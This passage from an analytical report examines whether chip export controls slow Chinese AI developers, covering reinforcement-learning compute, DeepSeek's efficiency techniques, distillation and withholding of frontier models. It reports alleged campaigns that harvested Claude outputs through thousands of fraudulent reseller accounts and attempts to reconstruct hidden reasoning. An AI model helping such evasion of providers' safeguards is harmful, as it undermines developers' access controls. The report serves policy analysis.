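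Closed laboratories may also gain an advantage from their users. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Nathan Lambert argues that RL has made it more important to have people using a model for real work. The makers of tools such as Claude Code and Codex see which tasks people bring and where the model fails, and they might train directly on that feedback. He calls this the first clear technical area in which closed laboratories can dominate. Gradient Flow's *China’s AI Strengths Are Real. So Are the Structural Drags Behind Them* describes a similar loop in which demanding users reveal failures, developers use those failures to train better models, and the better models attract more demanding users.

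Releasing open weights makes this harder for Chinese developers, because they normally learn nothing from work that people do with downloaded models on their own machines. When Moonshot stopped taking subscriptions for Kimi K3, it also turned away people whose failed requests could have become training tasks. But neither Lambert nor Gradient Flow measures how much user data improves a model, and companies such as Alibaba have many users of their own. The argument is plausible for coding agents but mostly untested for other uses.

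The advantage from using AI for AI research could grow fastest. A laboratory with ten times the compute can run ten times as many agents that write code, plan experiments and analyse results, and it may have better models to run them on. In April 2026 Epoch AI judged these gains noticeable but not game-changing, and expected that to change within a few years. The capability gap could then widen even if the compute ratio stayed fixed. For example, AI agents might raise the leader's yearly gain from better algorithms from threefold to 4.5-fold while the follower's stayed at threefold. With compute growing fivefold a year, the lag under the earlier formula would grow by about a month and a half each year, or less if the follower could copy the new algorithms. Agents also need chips to test their ideas, so running more of them leaves less compute for experiments.

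### Why followers have kept up

The strongest precedent against this view is DeepSeek-R1, which appeared about four months after o1-preview. According to Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, o1's large improvement came from a new training method, without much more training compute. Once DeepSeek had worked out the method, it could afford to use it. Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models* estimates that the reinforcement learning for R1 cost around $1 million, while leading laboratories often spent tens of millions on pre-training a single model.

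RL did not stay that cheap. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that spending $1 million on RL instead of $0.1 million was still enough for huge gains, but that companies were rapidly scaling up to hundreds of millions and billions. He saw this early stage as a temporary crossover point. R1 is good evidence that a follower can copy a new method quickly, but weak evidence that it can match the leader after the leader has spent a thousand times as much on it.

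Followers can also do less RL by training on the written reasoning of a stronger model. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning first learned from examples produced by OpenAI's o3-mini. Its RL stage then used less than 0.01% as much compute as its pre-training, and the model still did impressively on benchmarks. Imitation clearly reduces the RL needed to reach a level that others have already reached, though how far it can take a follower is a separate question.

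RL also makes better use of weak or scattered chips than pre-training does. In pre-training, all the chips have to share their results at every step, whereas in RL each attempt can run on its own group of chips, and the training program needs only the finished text and its score. A Chinese developer could therefore generate the attempts on Huawei chips, which offer about as much memory bandwidth per dollar as Nvidia's, and keep its Nvidia chips for the updates. Using scattered chips outside China has become harder, because the American rule of November 2026 adds up the capacity of data centres that share their work.

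DeepSeek's training software can pause an attempt when a more urgent job needs the chips and later resume from the same token, according to *DeepSeek-V4*. Restarting interrupted attempts from the beginning would be simpler, but short attempts are more likely to finish before an interruption, so the model would learn to write short answers. With this system, a company can train on chips that its customers leave idle, for example at night.

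Lambert is surprised that the best closed models did not pull further ahead between the second half of 2025 and mid-2026, given how much more compute their developers have. He credits the open laboratories' technical strength and their ability to keep up on established benchmarks. Those benchmarks mostly test skills that developers have trained for some time, where the S-curve has flattened and a lead in RL compute helps least. Closed models may therefore have an advantage on newer tasks that these benchmarks don't measure.

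### Publishing a model that its maker cannot serve

Letting a finished model think longer can raise its score without further training, but it adds to the cost of every question. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 88% on the ARC-AGI puzzles, compared with 75% for an average online worker. At its highest setting it cost about $3,000 per puzzle, according to *Scaling inference*, which also estimates that inference costs fall roughly tenfold a year. Ord estimates that the first reasoning models cost about 1% more to train than the models they were built from but needed around 30 times as many tokens for their headline results.

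Letting a model think longer can partly make up for smaller size and less training. DeepSeek offers V4 with three levels of reasoning effort. With a larger thinking budget, V4-Flash (13 billion active parameters) does about as well on reasoning tests as V4-Pro (49 billion). It still does worse on factual knowledge and the hardest agent tasks. DeepSeek also made an experimental version of V3.2, called Speciale, by relaxing the penalty on long answers during RL, and reported that it reasoned as well as Gemini 3 Pro.

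DeepSeek and Moonshot publish their models' weights, so their own shortage of chips for inference does not limit what others can get out of the models. An American cloud company can run V4-Pro at maximum effort on as many Nvidia chips as it can afford, and so can a government institute that measures the lag. DeepSeek's and Moonshot's trouble serving their own customers therefore did not lower the score that a tester with enough chips could obtain. If the models were closed, the shortage would limit everyone who used them, because customers would have to wait, pay more or accept less thinking.

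Publishing a model may even help the company's next one. A company that uses half of its chips to serve customers would double its training compute if other companies took over all of that work. By the earlier formula, doubling compute shortens the lag by about three months. But the company would lose revenue and user feedback, and after a few years the lost revenue could reduce its chip purchases by more than the number of chips it had freed.

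Other companies can also do some of the RL. Nvidia built Llama-Nemotron Ultra from Meta's open Llama 3.1 405B, using reasoning examples from DeepSeek-R1 and 140,000 H100-hours of RL, less than 1% of Llama's pre-training compute. The model's benchmark scores were comparable to those of R1 and o1. A company with plenty of chips could likewise download the weights of a Chinese model, do the RL that its developer lacked the chips for, and publish the improved version. The best open model would then depend less on how many chips its original developer had.

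Users who can reliably check answers can also let the model try many times. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of N independent attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^N. A model that solves a problem only 2% of the time therefore has an 87% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts. Cheng and colleagues found that RL often raised the success rate of single attempts but lowered the share of problems solved at least once in 1,024 attempts, especially in maths. In those cases, a user willing to run that many attempts would have done better with the model before RL. Software attacks are often easy to check, because an exploit either works or fails, so an attacker with many chips might get more out of an open model than its ordinary scores suggest. An attacker could do the same with a closed model, but its developer can notice thousands of similar attempts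 and suspend the account.

The developer's own shortage of inference chips still affects the capability of an open model during RL, because the model has to generate all of its practice attempts before its weights are published. The shortage matters much less after release.

### The phase to watch

A shortage of chips probably delays a follower most in RL on long tasks that are new to everyone. Each learning signal there takes a lot of compute, developing methods requires large experiments, and there are few finished examples to copy. The shortage matters next most in pre-training, since RL can achieve more with a larger base model. It matters least in serving the finished model, if the weights are open.

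So far, the extra compute needed for RL has not obviously slowed the followers. R1 trailed o1-preview by four months, and GLM-5.3 trailed by five to seven months in hacking, although the leaders had presumably spent far more on RL by then. Two intervals are too few to establish a trend, but the second should have been much longer if RL had made compute count for several times as much.

The most telling evidence would be a lag that grows on long agent tasks but stays the same on short ones, measured on the same open models. UK AISI's tests of GLM-5.2 found a longer lag in long attacks than on short tasks, as expected, but included only a few long attacks. Mozilla's analysis of METR's task lengths suggests instead that open models are catching up on longer tasks. Repeating AISI's comparison with each new open model would show whether the difference in lag between short and long tasks is growing.

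Comparing successive rounds of RL on the same base model could separate a shortage of RL from a shortage of pre-training. Z.ai reports that further training of GLM-5.2's base model more than doubled its score on the Chrome vulnerabilities. The base model had evidently not reached its ceiling, so more RL could still help, whether the company had lacked the chips, the tasks or the time for it. If further RL on the same base stops helping while closed models continue to improve, the developer that is behind will need a larger base model, which more RL or inference compute cannot fully replace.

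## Efficiency gains, imitation and distillation

The third premise is that Chinese developers cannot make up for missing chips with better methods, whether they invent these, copy them or train on the outputs of American models. Their methods have improved a great deal, but so have American ones, and only the difference affects the gap. If a new technique makes the leader's compute a times as productive and the follower's b times, the effective ratio between them changes from R to

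R × a / b.

The ratio therefore changes only if the two sides benefit unequally.

### Cheaper for everyone

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, separate two effects that news about cheap models tends to run together. They write a model's performance as

p = fₐ(fₕ(i)),

where an investment of i dollars buys fₕ(i) operations on the chips of the day, and the algorithms of the day, fₐ, turn those operations into performance. Both functions improve over time. As a result, a fixed level of performance gets cheaper, which they call the access effect. Training a program to recognise images in the ImageNet collection with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. At the same time, anyone who goes on spending $1,000 gets a better program than before, which is the performance effect. Capabilities therefore spread to developers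 with less money while those with the most money keep reaching new ones first.

A Chinese model that matches last year's American one at a tenth of the cost is an example of the access effect, which can happen even if the American lead hasn't shrunk. The lead does shrink on tasks where performance has a ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so extra compute now barely improves them and small developers have caught up. Benchmarks on which models score close to full marks hide a compute advantage in the same way. Pilz and colleagues add that the lead widens when large developers raise their spending faster than others, as they have done, and because they can keep their best algorithms secret.

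### Three rates of algorithmic progress

Estimates of how quickly algorithms improve range from about threefold to sixtyfold a year, mainly because they measure different things.

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) gives the lowest estimate. It found that the compute needed to predict text equally well had halved about every eight months, a nearly threefold gain in efficiency each year. It covers models up to 2023 and measures only text prediction, so it misses most of what developers have since gained from reasoning training. A later estimate from researchers at Epoch AI, based on benchmark scores, is about sixfold a year. This includes improvements made after pre-training, but its range is wide enough that threefold is still possible.

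*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) gives the highest figures, 16- to 60-fold a year. They measure how quickly the training compute needed for a given score falls once a model has reached it. The first model to reach a score often uses more compute than necessary, because its developer did not know which parts of the training method mattered. Later developers know that the score is achievable, can read about some of the methods and can train on the first model's answers. They may also tune their models to the benchmark, which would exaggerate the rate.

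The catch-up rate describes a follower's position most directly because it is the only one that includes imitation. At 16- to 60-fold a year, a follower whose own compute stayed flat would make up a tenfold deficit in seven to ten months. This does not show that followers could advance the frontier that fast, since the rate depends on someone else having got there first. The three- and sixfold rates are closer to what a leader can expect from its own research. If both sides improve sixfold a year instead of threefold, the compute ratio stays the same, but the lag under the earlier formula falls from ten months to eight because both are improving faster.

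### How DeepSeek saves compute

DeepSeek's V3 model of December 2024 combined several savings, all described in its technical report.

The largest efficiency gain comes from a sparse design called mixture of experts. V3 has 671 billion parameters, but most of them sit in groups called experts, with 256 in each of most layers. For every token, a small routing network scores these experts and activates the best eight, along with one that always runs. Each token therefore uses only 37 billion parameters. V3 was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took an estimated 3.3 × 10^24 operations by the usual rule of six per active parameter per token. Using all the parameters for every token would have taken about 18 times as many. The real saving is smaller, because a model that used all of them would also have been more capable.

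The second technique compresses what the model stores about the text. While writing, a language model stores numbers for each earlier token so that it does not have to reprocess the whole text. In a standard design with V3's dimensions, this takes 32,768 numbers per token in every layer. V3 stores a compressed version of 512 numbers, plus 64 that record the token's position, which is 57 times fewer in total. It recovers what it needs by multiplying the compressed numbers by learned matrices. This mostly saves memory when the model is running, so DeepSeek can serve more users per chip and generate more attempts in reinforcement learning.

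V3 also does most of its training arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, which the chips process twice as fast. Small values can round to zero at this precision, so DeepSeek's engineers gave each small block of numbers its own scale and added up the results at higher precision. In their tests on smaller models, the training error stayed within 0.25% of the 16-bit version's.

A year later, DeepSeek added sparse attention in V3.2. For each new token, the model scores all the earlier ones using little compute, then fully compares the new token with only the 2,048 most relevant. In a text of 128,000 tokens, the full comparison covers less than 2% of the tokens. This is most useful for agents, whose tasks produce very long texts.

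DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips for about 2.8 million GPU-hours, or 57 days if all of them ran continuously. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour, that comes to $5.6 million. This widely publicized figure covers only the final training of one model. DeepSeek says it excludes earlier research and experiments, and it also leaves out salaries and data costs. Final runs took 10% to 23% of research compute at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai. If the share was similar at DeepSeek, the whole effort used $25 million to $58 million of compute. Buying the chips at $30,000 each would have cost about $61 million.

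Even so, V3 was efficient. It scored four points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index than Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released five months earlier, with less than a tenth of the training compute. Llama's efficiency may have been easy to beat, since Meta had chosen a simple design that uses every parameter for every token. Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued in January 2025 that V3 was roughly in line with the ordinary fall in costs, and that the only surprise was that a Chinese company got there first. He runs a competitor and was arguing for export controls at the time, but his claim is hard to dismiss given how quickly costs were falling everywhere.

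Very little of this remained an advantage for DeepSeek alone. Mixture of experts was an old idea that DeepSeek popularized in large open models, and Luong describes it as standard in leading models on both sides. DeepSeek published its other techniques in detail, so American laboratories could adopt any they did not already have.

One of DeepSeek's techniques mainly helped DeepSeek itself. To cope with the H800's slow connections, the company set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processors to handle data traffic and scheduled the rest to calculate while data was in transit. An American laboratory with H100s had less to gain from this. But the technique addresses a limitation that the export controls created, and it cannot make up for having 2,048 chips instead of 20,000.

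### Inventing and copying

In its April 2026 essay, Epoch AI considers three ways a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute could keep up: inventing better methods, copying the leader's methods and using the leader's models.

Epoch AI concludes that invention doesn't favour compute-poor laboratories and may well favour compute-rich ones. Scarcity can force researchers to be clever, and a laboratory with small training runs can risk an untested design because it loses less if the design fails. DeepSeek's compressed memory is a good example. But testing ideas takes compute too, and compute-rich laboratories can pay for the best researchers. A junior researcher earns around $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, and the American salaries are still about twice as high after adjusting for the cost of living. OpenAI and Google also developed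 modern language models, the laws that relate their performance to scale, and reasoning models.

This seems right for the inventions that changed the field, but less certain for the many small efficiency gains that add up between them. Outsiders see the gains that DeepSeek publishes but almost none of those that OpenAI keeps secret, so a count of known inventions would, if anything, overstate China's share.

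Copying has a better record. After Google DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, a small academic team built a rival called RoseTTAFold from the few details then public. The team published it in July 2021, on the same day that DeepMind published AlphaFold 2's method. RoseTTAFold used roughly half the training compute and scored about 80% on a standard accuracy measure, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2. Reasoning models spread within months of OpenAI's o1, and Epoch AI repeats a rumour that Anthropic had reproduced the method about two weeks after OpenAI announced it.

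If the rumour is true, copying also helps companies with plenty of compute, such as Anthropic, which makes it a weak equaliser. Researchers and ideas move in both directions, and Chinese developers who publish their weights and methods are easier to copy than laboratories that publish neither. Copying does spare followers failed experiments, but MiniMax and Zhipu still spend far more on experiments than on final training runs, so they evidently can't learn everything they need from others. Epoch AI doubts that copying comes close to making up for a tenfold difference.

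### What distillation can transfer

Of the three routes, only distillation clearly favours the follower, because a leader gains little by training on a weaker model's answers.

Strictly speaking, distillation trains a student model on the probabilities that a teacher model gives to every possible next token. Owners of closed models don't usually reveal these in full, so rivals have to train on the models' text instead. A student can still learn a lot this way. DeepSeek collected 800,000 examples written or selected with the help of R1, about 4 billion tokens, and trained smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family on them. Epoch AI compares the results on AIME and MATH, which consist of competition problems, and GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions.

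| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The saving depends heavily on the test. The distilled models needed several times less pre-training compute than ordinary Qwen models to reach the same GPQA score, and at least hundreds of times less to reach the same MATH score. Alibaba trained Qwen2.5 on about 18 trillion tokens, so pre-training the 32-billion-parameter model took roughly as much compute as pre-training R1's base, yet the distilled version still did worse than R1 on all three tests. The 7-billion-parameter model took about a quarter as much compute. Its distilled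 version kept 95% of R1's MATH score but only 69% of its GPQA score, presumably because a small model can imitate a way of reasoning more easily than it can store facts.

DeepSeek also trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model directly with reinforcement learning, instead of distillation, for more than 10,000 steps. That model scored 47% on AIME, far below the distilled model's 72.6%, so distilling from a strong model was clearly the better option for a developer with few chips.

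Savings look smaller in broader comparisons. Olmo 3, an American open model, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training data. Its developers used distillation along with other methods, so Epoch AI treats sixfold as an upper limit on distillation's contribution. OpenAI's "mini" models are probably several times smaller than the models they learn from, yet people comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. The mini models do noticeably worse on tests of knowledge, however. From this limited evidence, Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation shrinks a tenfold compute deficit severalfold but does not close it.

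The evidence doesn't support a much firmer guess, because one of these comparisons counts training data, another counts parameters, and neither measure converts neatly into compute. Distillation also can't replace a follower's own reinforcement learning on long tasks, where a model has to learn from its own mistakes. A student model trained on a teacher's answers to test-like questions may look better on benchmarks than it is in use, which would fit the longer lag of open models on private tests.

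### The accusations

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic doesn't sell access in China, so the labs allegedly went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at a time and mixed the labs' requests with those of ordinary customers. The accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, which a busy programmer could easily reach.

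DeepSeek allegedly had Claude write out the reasoning behind finished answers and grade other answers against a list of criteria, which provided scores for reinforcement learning. Moonshot and MiniMax concentrated on coding and tool use. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours, which suggests that it considered the newest outputs much more valuable than those it already had.

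The three campaigns differed greatly in size, and DeepSeek's was the smallest. It had less than a fifth as many exchanges with Claude as the examples it had used to distil R1 into Qwen. These exchanges could have improved particular skills, but they are too few to explain the overall abilities of a model trained on trillions of tokens. By contrast, MiniMax's 13 million exchanges would contain 130 billion tokens, about thirty times as many as the R1 examples, assuming 10,000 tokens per exchange, a rough figure that Epoch AI takes from Nathan Lambert.

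Anthropic says it traced the accounts through internet addresses, payment methods and data that matched the public profiles of laboratory staff, in some cases with confirmation from other companies. Outsiders cannot check this. Anthropic competes with the three laboratories and has long supported export controls. It used the announcement to argue for those controls, saying that rapid Chinese progress depended in significant part on American models and that distilling at scale requires advanced chips.

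The second claim is weaker than it sounds. MiniMax's models of that period used about 10 billion parameters per token, so training one on 130 billion tokens would take about 8 × 10^21 operations, which 200 H100s could complete in little more than a day at ordinary efficiency. Anthropic's own chips had already done the most compute-intensive part. The claim is stronger when a laboratory collects tasks and grades for reinforcement learning, because it must then generate all the attempts itself.

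OpenAI made a similar accusation the same month in a letter to the House committee on China, reporting signs that DeepSeek was still trying to distil American models and was using new methods to hide it, according to Defense One's *Experts call for halt of AI chip exports to China*. The White House followed on 23 April with a memo by its technology adviser, Michael Kratsios. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that he said such campaigns let foreign developers release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost. His wording, "appear", allows for the copies being worse than their scores suggest.

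### Threats and denials

The American response has so far been mostly warnings. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubted from the start that the White House plan would frighten Chinese labs. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported that an interagency panel had approved putting DeepSeek on the Entity List in June, but that the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions against companies whose distillation amounted to theft of intellectual property.

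On 8 September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published a joint advisory. AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026) reports that it named DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai and said the distillation had begun by late 2024. The agencies went further than Anthropic had. CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft* reports that they called distillation the "critical core" of these companies' model development rather than a supplement to it. Anthropic said it had disrupted further campaigns from seven Chinese laboratories, with the largest campaign linked to Alibaba, according to ThePrint.

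China's commerce ministry called the advisory groundless. It said that distillation is a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and that calling it an attack is a double standard. Chen and Li (2026) also report, in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, that the ministry threatened to retaliate if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies. The ministry is right that the technique is common and legal, but neither it nor the companies addressed in any detail the narrower charge about false accounts and broken terms of service. In private, at talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials were a little more flexible. They said they were open to acting against real theft but made no commitments, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*.

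Washington blacklisted an Alibaba subsidiary in November, citing the risk that the company would divert chips. Global Times' *Alibaba rejects US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary* mentions no charge of distillation. It is easier to write rules about chips, which are shipped across borders, than about distillation, which relies on questions that look much like any other user's.

The American companies therefore rely mainly on their own defences. Anthropic has built software that looks for coordinated accounts and for requests designed to draw out reasoning. It shares its findings with other laboratories, has tightened checks on the education and research accounts that resellers exploited, and is working on ways to make Claude's answers less useful as training data without making them worse for customers. These measures make distillation more expensive, but it is very cheap to begin with.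 At $15 per million tokens, 130 billion tokens would cost about $2 million, compared with the $141 million that MiniMax had reported for research compute.

### How much would change without it

Lambert, writing in Interconnects, thinks that distillation helps Chinese laboratories, especially with benchmark scores, but is "not a panacea", and that new restrictions would not decide the balance between open and closed models. A US official, however, said in a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times that Washington regards industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. But two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one of several factors, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

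Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that distillation had spread from universities into industry. But the examples are modest. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, for instance, turned about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 into 10,750 training examples for a Qwen model. Such examples show that distillation is routine in China, but they provide little evidence of how much it has contributed to the strongest models.

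Under the earlier formula, losing a threefold saving from distillation would lengthen a five-month lag to ten months, a bigger effect than losing all rented and smuggled chips. But laboratories are very unlikely to lose the whole saving, because they would keep the data they have already collected. They could also learn from each other's open models, which nobody can stop them from querying, and make more of their own training data, as Liang said DeepSeek had begun to do. Lambert's view is therefore the better forecast of what restrictions will achieve, even if the officials are right about how much distillation has helped.

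The record of 2026 fits this. Anthropic exposed the first campaigns in February, and Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 still came out within about half a year without an obvious setback. But the campaigns had continued in the meantime, so nobody has yet seen how these laboratories do without American models to distill.

ByteDance may provide a better test of how much distillation matters. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, has forbidden the company's AI division to distil any models but its own, according to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*. One report attributed the ban to fear of the White House. Another paraphrased him as saying that copying Claude could keep narrowing the gap but would hardly ever put ByteDance ahead. If ByteDance's models now fall behind those of Chinese rivals with less compute, distillation must matter a lot, but if they keep pace, Lambert's case becomes much stronger.

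In September, Bessent, like Zhang, said that Chinese companies can never get ahead because they distil American models. That may be true, and it matters for the rivalry between the two countries. But a developer planning a delayed release loses its head start as soon as an open model comes close, even if that model never gets ahead.

### Keeping the best models off the market

To distil a model, a rival must be able to query it. A closed developer could therefore prevent distillation of its strongest model by not selling access to it, or by selling access only to customers it trusts, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026.

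Suppose a follower would be L₀ months behind the true frontier without any distillation, and L₁ months behind the best model on sale with it. If the best model on sale is m months behind the best one that exists, and distillation never lifts a student above its teacher, the follower's distance from the true frontier is

the smaller of L₀ and L₁ + m.

If a follower is ten months behind the frontier without distillation and five months behind with it, holding the best model back for three months leaves the follower eight months behind. After five months of withholding, the lag reaches ten months, so distillation no longer helps the follower get closer to the frontier and a longer delay adds nothing. The published lag counts only models on sale, so it would not grow and might even shrink.

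Withholding a model keeps its abilities from followers only if every leading laboratory does the same, since a follower needs just one strong model to learn from. While Anthropic was restricting Mythos Preview, OpenAI was selling GPT-5.5, which had made a similar jump in hacking ability. About five months after Mythos Preview, the open GLM-5.3 could also build complete exploits on its own. Z.ai may have learned from GPT-5.5 or developed the ability through its own training, but withholding one model evidently did not keep the ability out of open weights for long.

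Unauthorised users can also gain access to restricted models. Defense One mentions a Bloomberg report that a small group did so with Mythos within weeks. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says that one distillation case up to August involved a model of the Mythos or Fable class, while all the other misuse it describes involved less capable Anthropic models. Fable was on general sale, so this case need not have involved a restricted model. The report describes only one such case, which suggests that most distillers were still using weaker models as teachers.

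Withholding a model is also expensive. The laboratories pay for their chips partly by selling their best models, and a company that holds one back for half a year gives its competitors that time to win its customers. A cheaper compromise is to sell the model but hide its reasoning or have it refuse requests in the most dangerous fields. This makes it less useful for training rivals' models in the abilities that worry a cautious developer, although Moonshot's alleged attempts to reconstruct Claude's hidden reasoning suggest that rivals will try to get around these restrictions too.

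## Whether the best Chinese models will stay open

The fourth premise is that the best open weights will keep coming from the developers that the chip controls constrain. That depends on their willingness to publish as well as on their chips. If developer i trails the best closed model by Lᵢ months, the lag of open models is

L = the smallest Lᵢ among the developers that publish.

When a developer stops publishing its models, L rises only if that developer had the best open model, and then only to the next-best publisher's lag. Suppose four Chinese developers are about equally good, and each has an even chance of keeping its next flagship closed. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one publishes is 15 in 16. But a government rule could stop all four at once, so Beijing's policy matters more than any single company's.

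### Why developers give models away

Developers earn nothing directly from publishing a model. According to Hindustan Times' *China’s Lead in Open-Source AI Jolts Washington and Silicon Valley* (August 2025), they spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and hope its users will buy other services, much as Google makes money from the products it bundles with its free Android system.

Foreign adoption is the most visible benefit of releasing models openly. Luong counted more than 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family on the model-sharing site Hugging Face in March 2026. Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* reports that Rakuten launched Japan's largest model that month, partly with government money, and that the model's configuration files showed it was built on DeepSeek V3. A chip shortage makes open release more attractive,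 because foreign users run the model on their own hardware. But if the shortage makes Chinese models noticeably worse than other open models, foreign developers will build on the others instead.

Publication also helps with hiring. In his July 2024 interview, Liang said that DeepSeek loses little by giving work away and that engineers take pride in seeing others follow it. This matters to a company that pays new researchers much less than OpenAI does. However, researchers also want chips for their experiments, and richer companies can use published papers to find people to recruit.

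Chinese consumers are less willing to pay for software, and Luong reports that Beijing subsidises access to models to compensate. A Chinese developer therefore gains less than an American one would from keeping its weights closed. A chip shortage may weaken this reason to release weights too, since customers will probably pay more for access when computing is scarce.

Chip supply affects this decision most directly through serving capacity. When more customers want a model than its developer can serve, publishing the weights sends some of them to other hosting companies, but the developer loses no sales as long as enough remain to fill its capacity. Competing hosts may still force it to cut its prices. Moonshot was in this position after launching Kimi K3. If more chips raise a developer's capacity above demand, every customer who leaves costs it money. A looser chip supply could therefore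 lead Chinese developers to publish weights less often.

The pattern among companies fits this. In July 2026, Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* noted that the top products of Alibaba and ByteDance, two of China's largest buyers of chips, were closed. Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax have far fewer chips and publish their top models. But Alibaba and ByteDance can also sell closed models through their other large businesses, so chips may not be the reason they keep them closed. In March 2025, Yoon warned in *Why China is suddenly flooding the market with powerful AI models* that Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent might eventually restrict access to earn revenue and protect their intellectual property, as American companies do.

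### Alibaba's reversals and DeepSeek's conditions

Alibaba has repeatedly changed course on whether to open its models. It kept Qwen3.7-Max closed, announced in July 2026 that it would publish Qwen3.8, and then launched Qwen4-Max on 16 November without the weights. The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals* reports that the company promised to publish smaller versions soon.

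Users of open models have lost little so far. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) gives some of Alibaba's own test results. Qwen4-Max scored 48.5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, far below the 67.2 of Kimi K3.1, which anyone can download. On DeepSWE, another coding test, Qwen4-Max scored 75.7 and narrowly beat Claude Opus 5.5. Alibaba also says that Qwen4-Max beat Kimi K3.1 Pro on coding benchmarks. With such uneven results, Qwen4-Max is not clearly better than the best open model, so withholding it hardly changes L.

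DeepSeek's plans matter more. Liang had pledged that DeepSeek would publish the same model it uses. On 3 December 2026, the company released a policy that makes publication conditional. According to Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026), the policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. Its requirements rise through three levels as a model's abilities in one of these areas approach the most advanced available. DeepSeek will test models intended for download with its online service's filters switched off, because the filters don't come with the weights.

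Under the policy, approval to offer a model online does not include approval to publish it. DeepSeek could therefore sell access to a model without publishing it, which Liang's pledge seemed to rule out. DeepSeek has not said it will do this with any particular model. Each area is judged separately under the policy, so a model well behind the leaders overall could still stay closed because of its hacking ability.

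Other developers may follow DeepSeek's lead. Epoch AI notes that Baidu gave up its commitment to closed models with ERNIE 4.5 and cited DeepSeek as a reason. If DeepSeek's success persuaded others to publish their models, its caution could persuade some of them to stop.

### Whether the money will last

Lambert argued in his mid-2026 Interconnects essay that the contest between open and closed models is largely about who can afford to continue. He thought Chinese developers of open models had enough compute to keep pace on established benchmarks, but expected them to run into funding difficulties before other open developers, possibly by the end of 2026. He expected those difficulties to affect their models three to nine months later.

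DeepSeek is not short of money. Its second funding round, in November, raised 100 to 105.5 billion yuan (about $15 billion) and valued the company at about 615.5 billion yuan, according to unnamed people cited in IT之家's *DeepSeek 关联公司新增增值电信业务* (2026). Liang still holds about 67% of the shares, so the new investors can't easily make him close the models, but they will eventually want a return. On 24 November DeepSeek's operating company added telecom services, a category that includes data centres and online information services, to its registered lines of business. DeepSeek may be preparing to sell more access to its models.

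Chips therefore limit DeepSeek more than money does, as Liang had told his investors. Lambert's forecast is more plausible for smaller developers. MiniMax raised $619 million in its Hong Kong listing, according to Luong, and had reported spending $141 million on research compute. If that spending tripled every year, the proceeds would cover about 14 months of it, ignoring revenue and all other costs. Chip rules can also make money harder to raise, because they lower the share prices of developers such as MiniMax.

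If funding trouble had begun in December 2026, Lambert's range would put the effects between March and September 2027. The loss of rented chips and the memory shortage should also start to affect published models in about the middle of 2027, so the causes of a slowdown in that period will be hard to separate.

### Beijing's draft export rule

Beijing has sent mixed signals about open AI models. In July 2026 Reuters reported that China's Ministry of Commerce had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to the most advanced models, both open and closed. On 17 July Xi Jinping told attendees at an AI conference in Shanghai to seize a "rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026).

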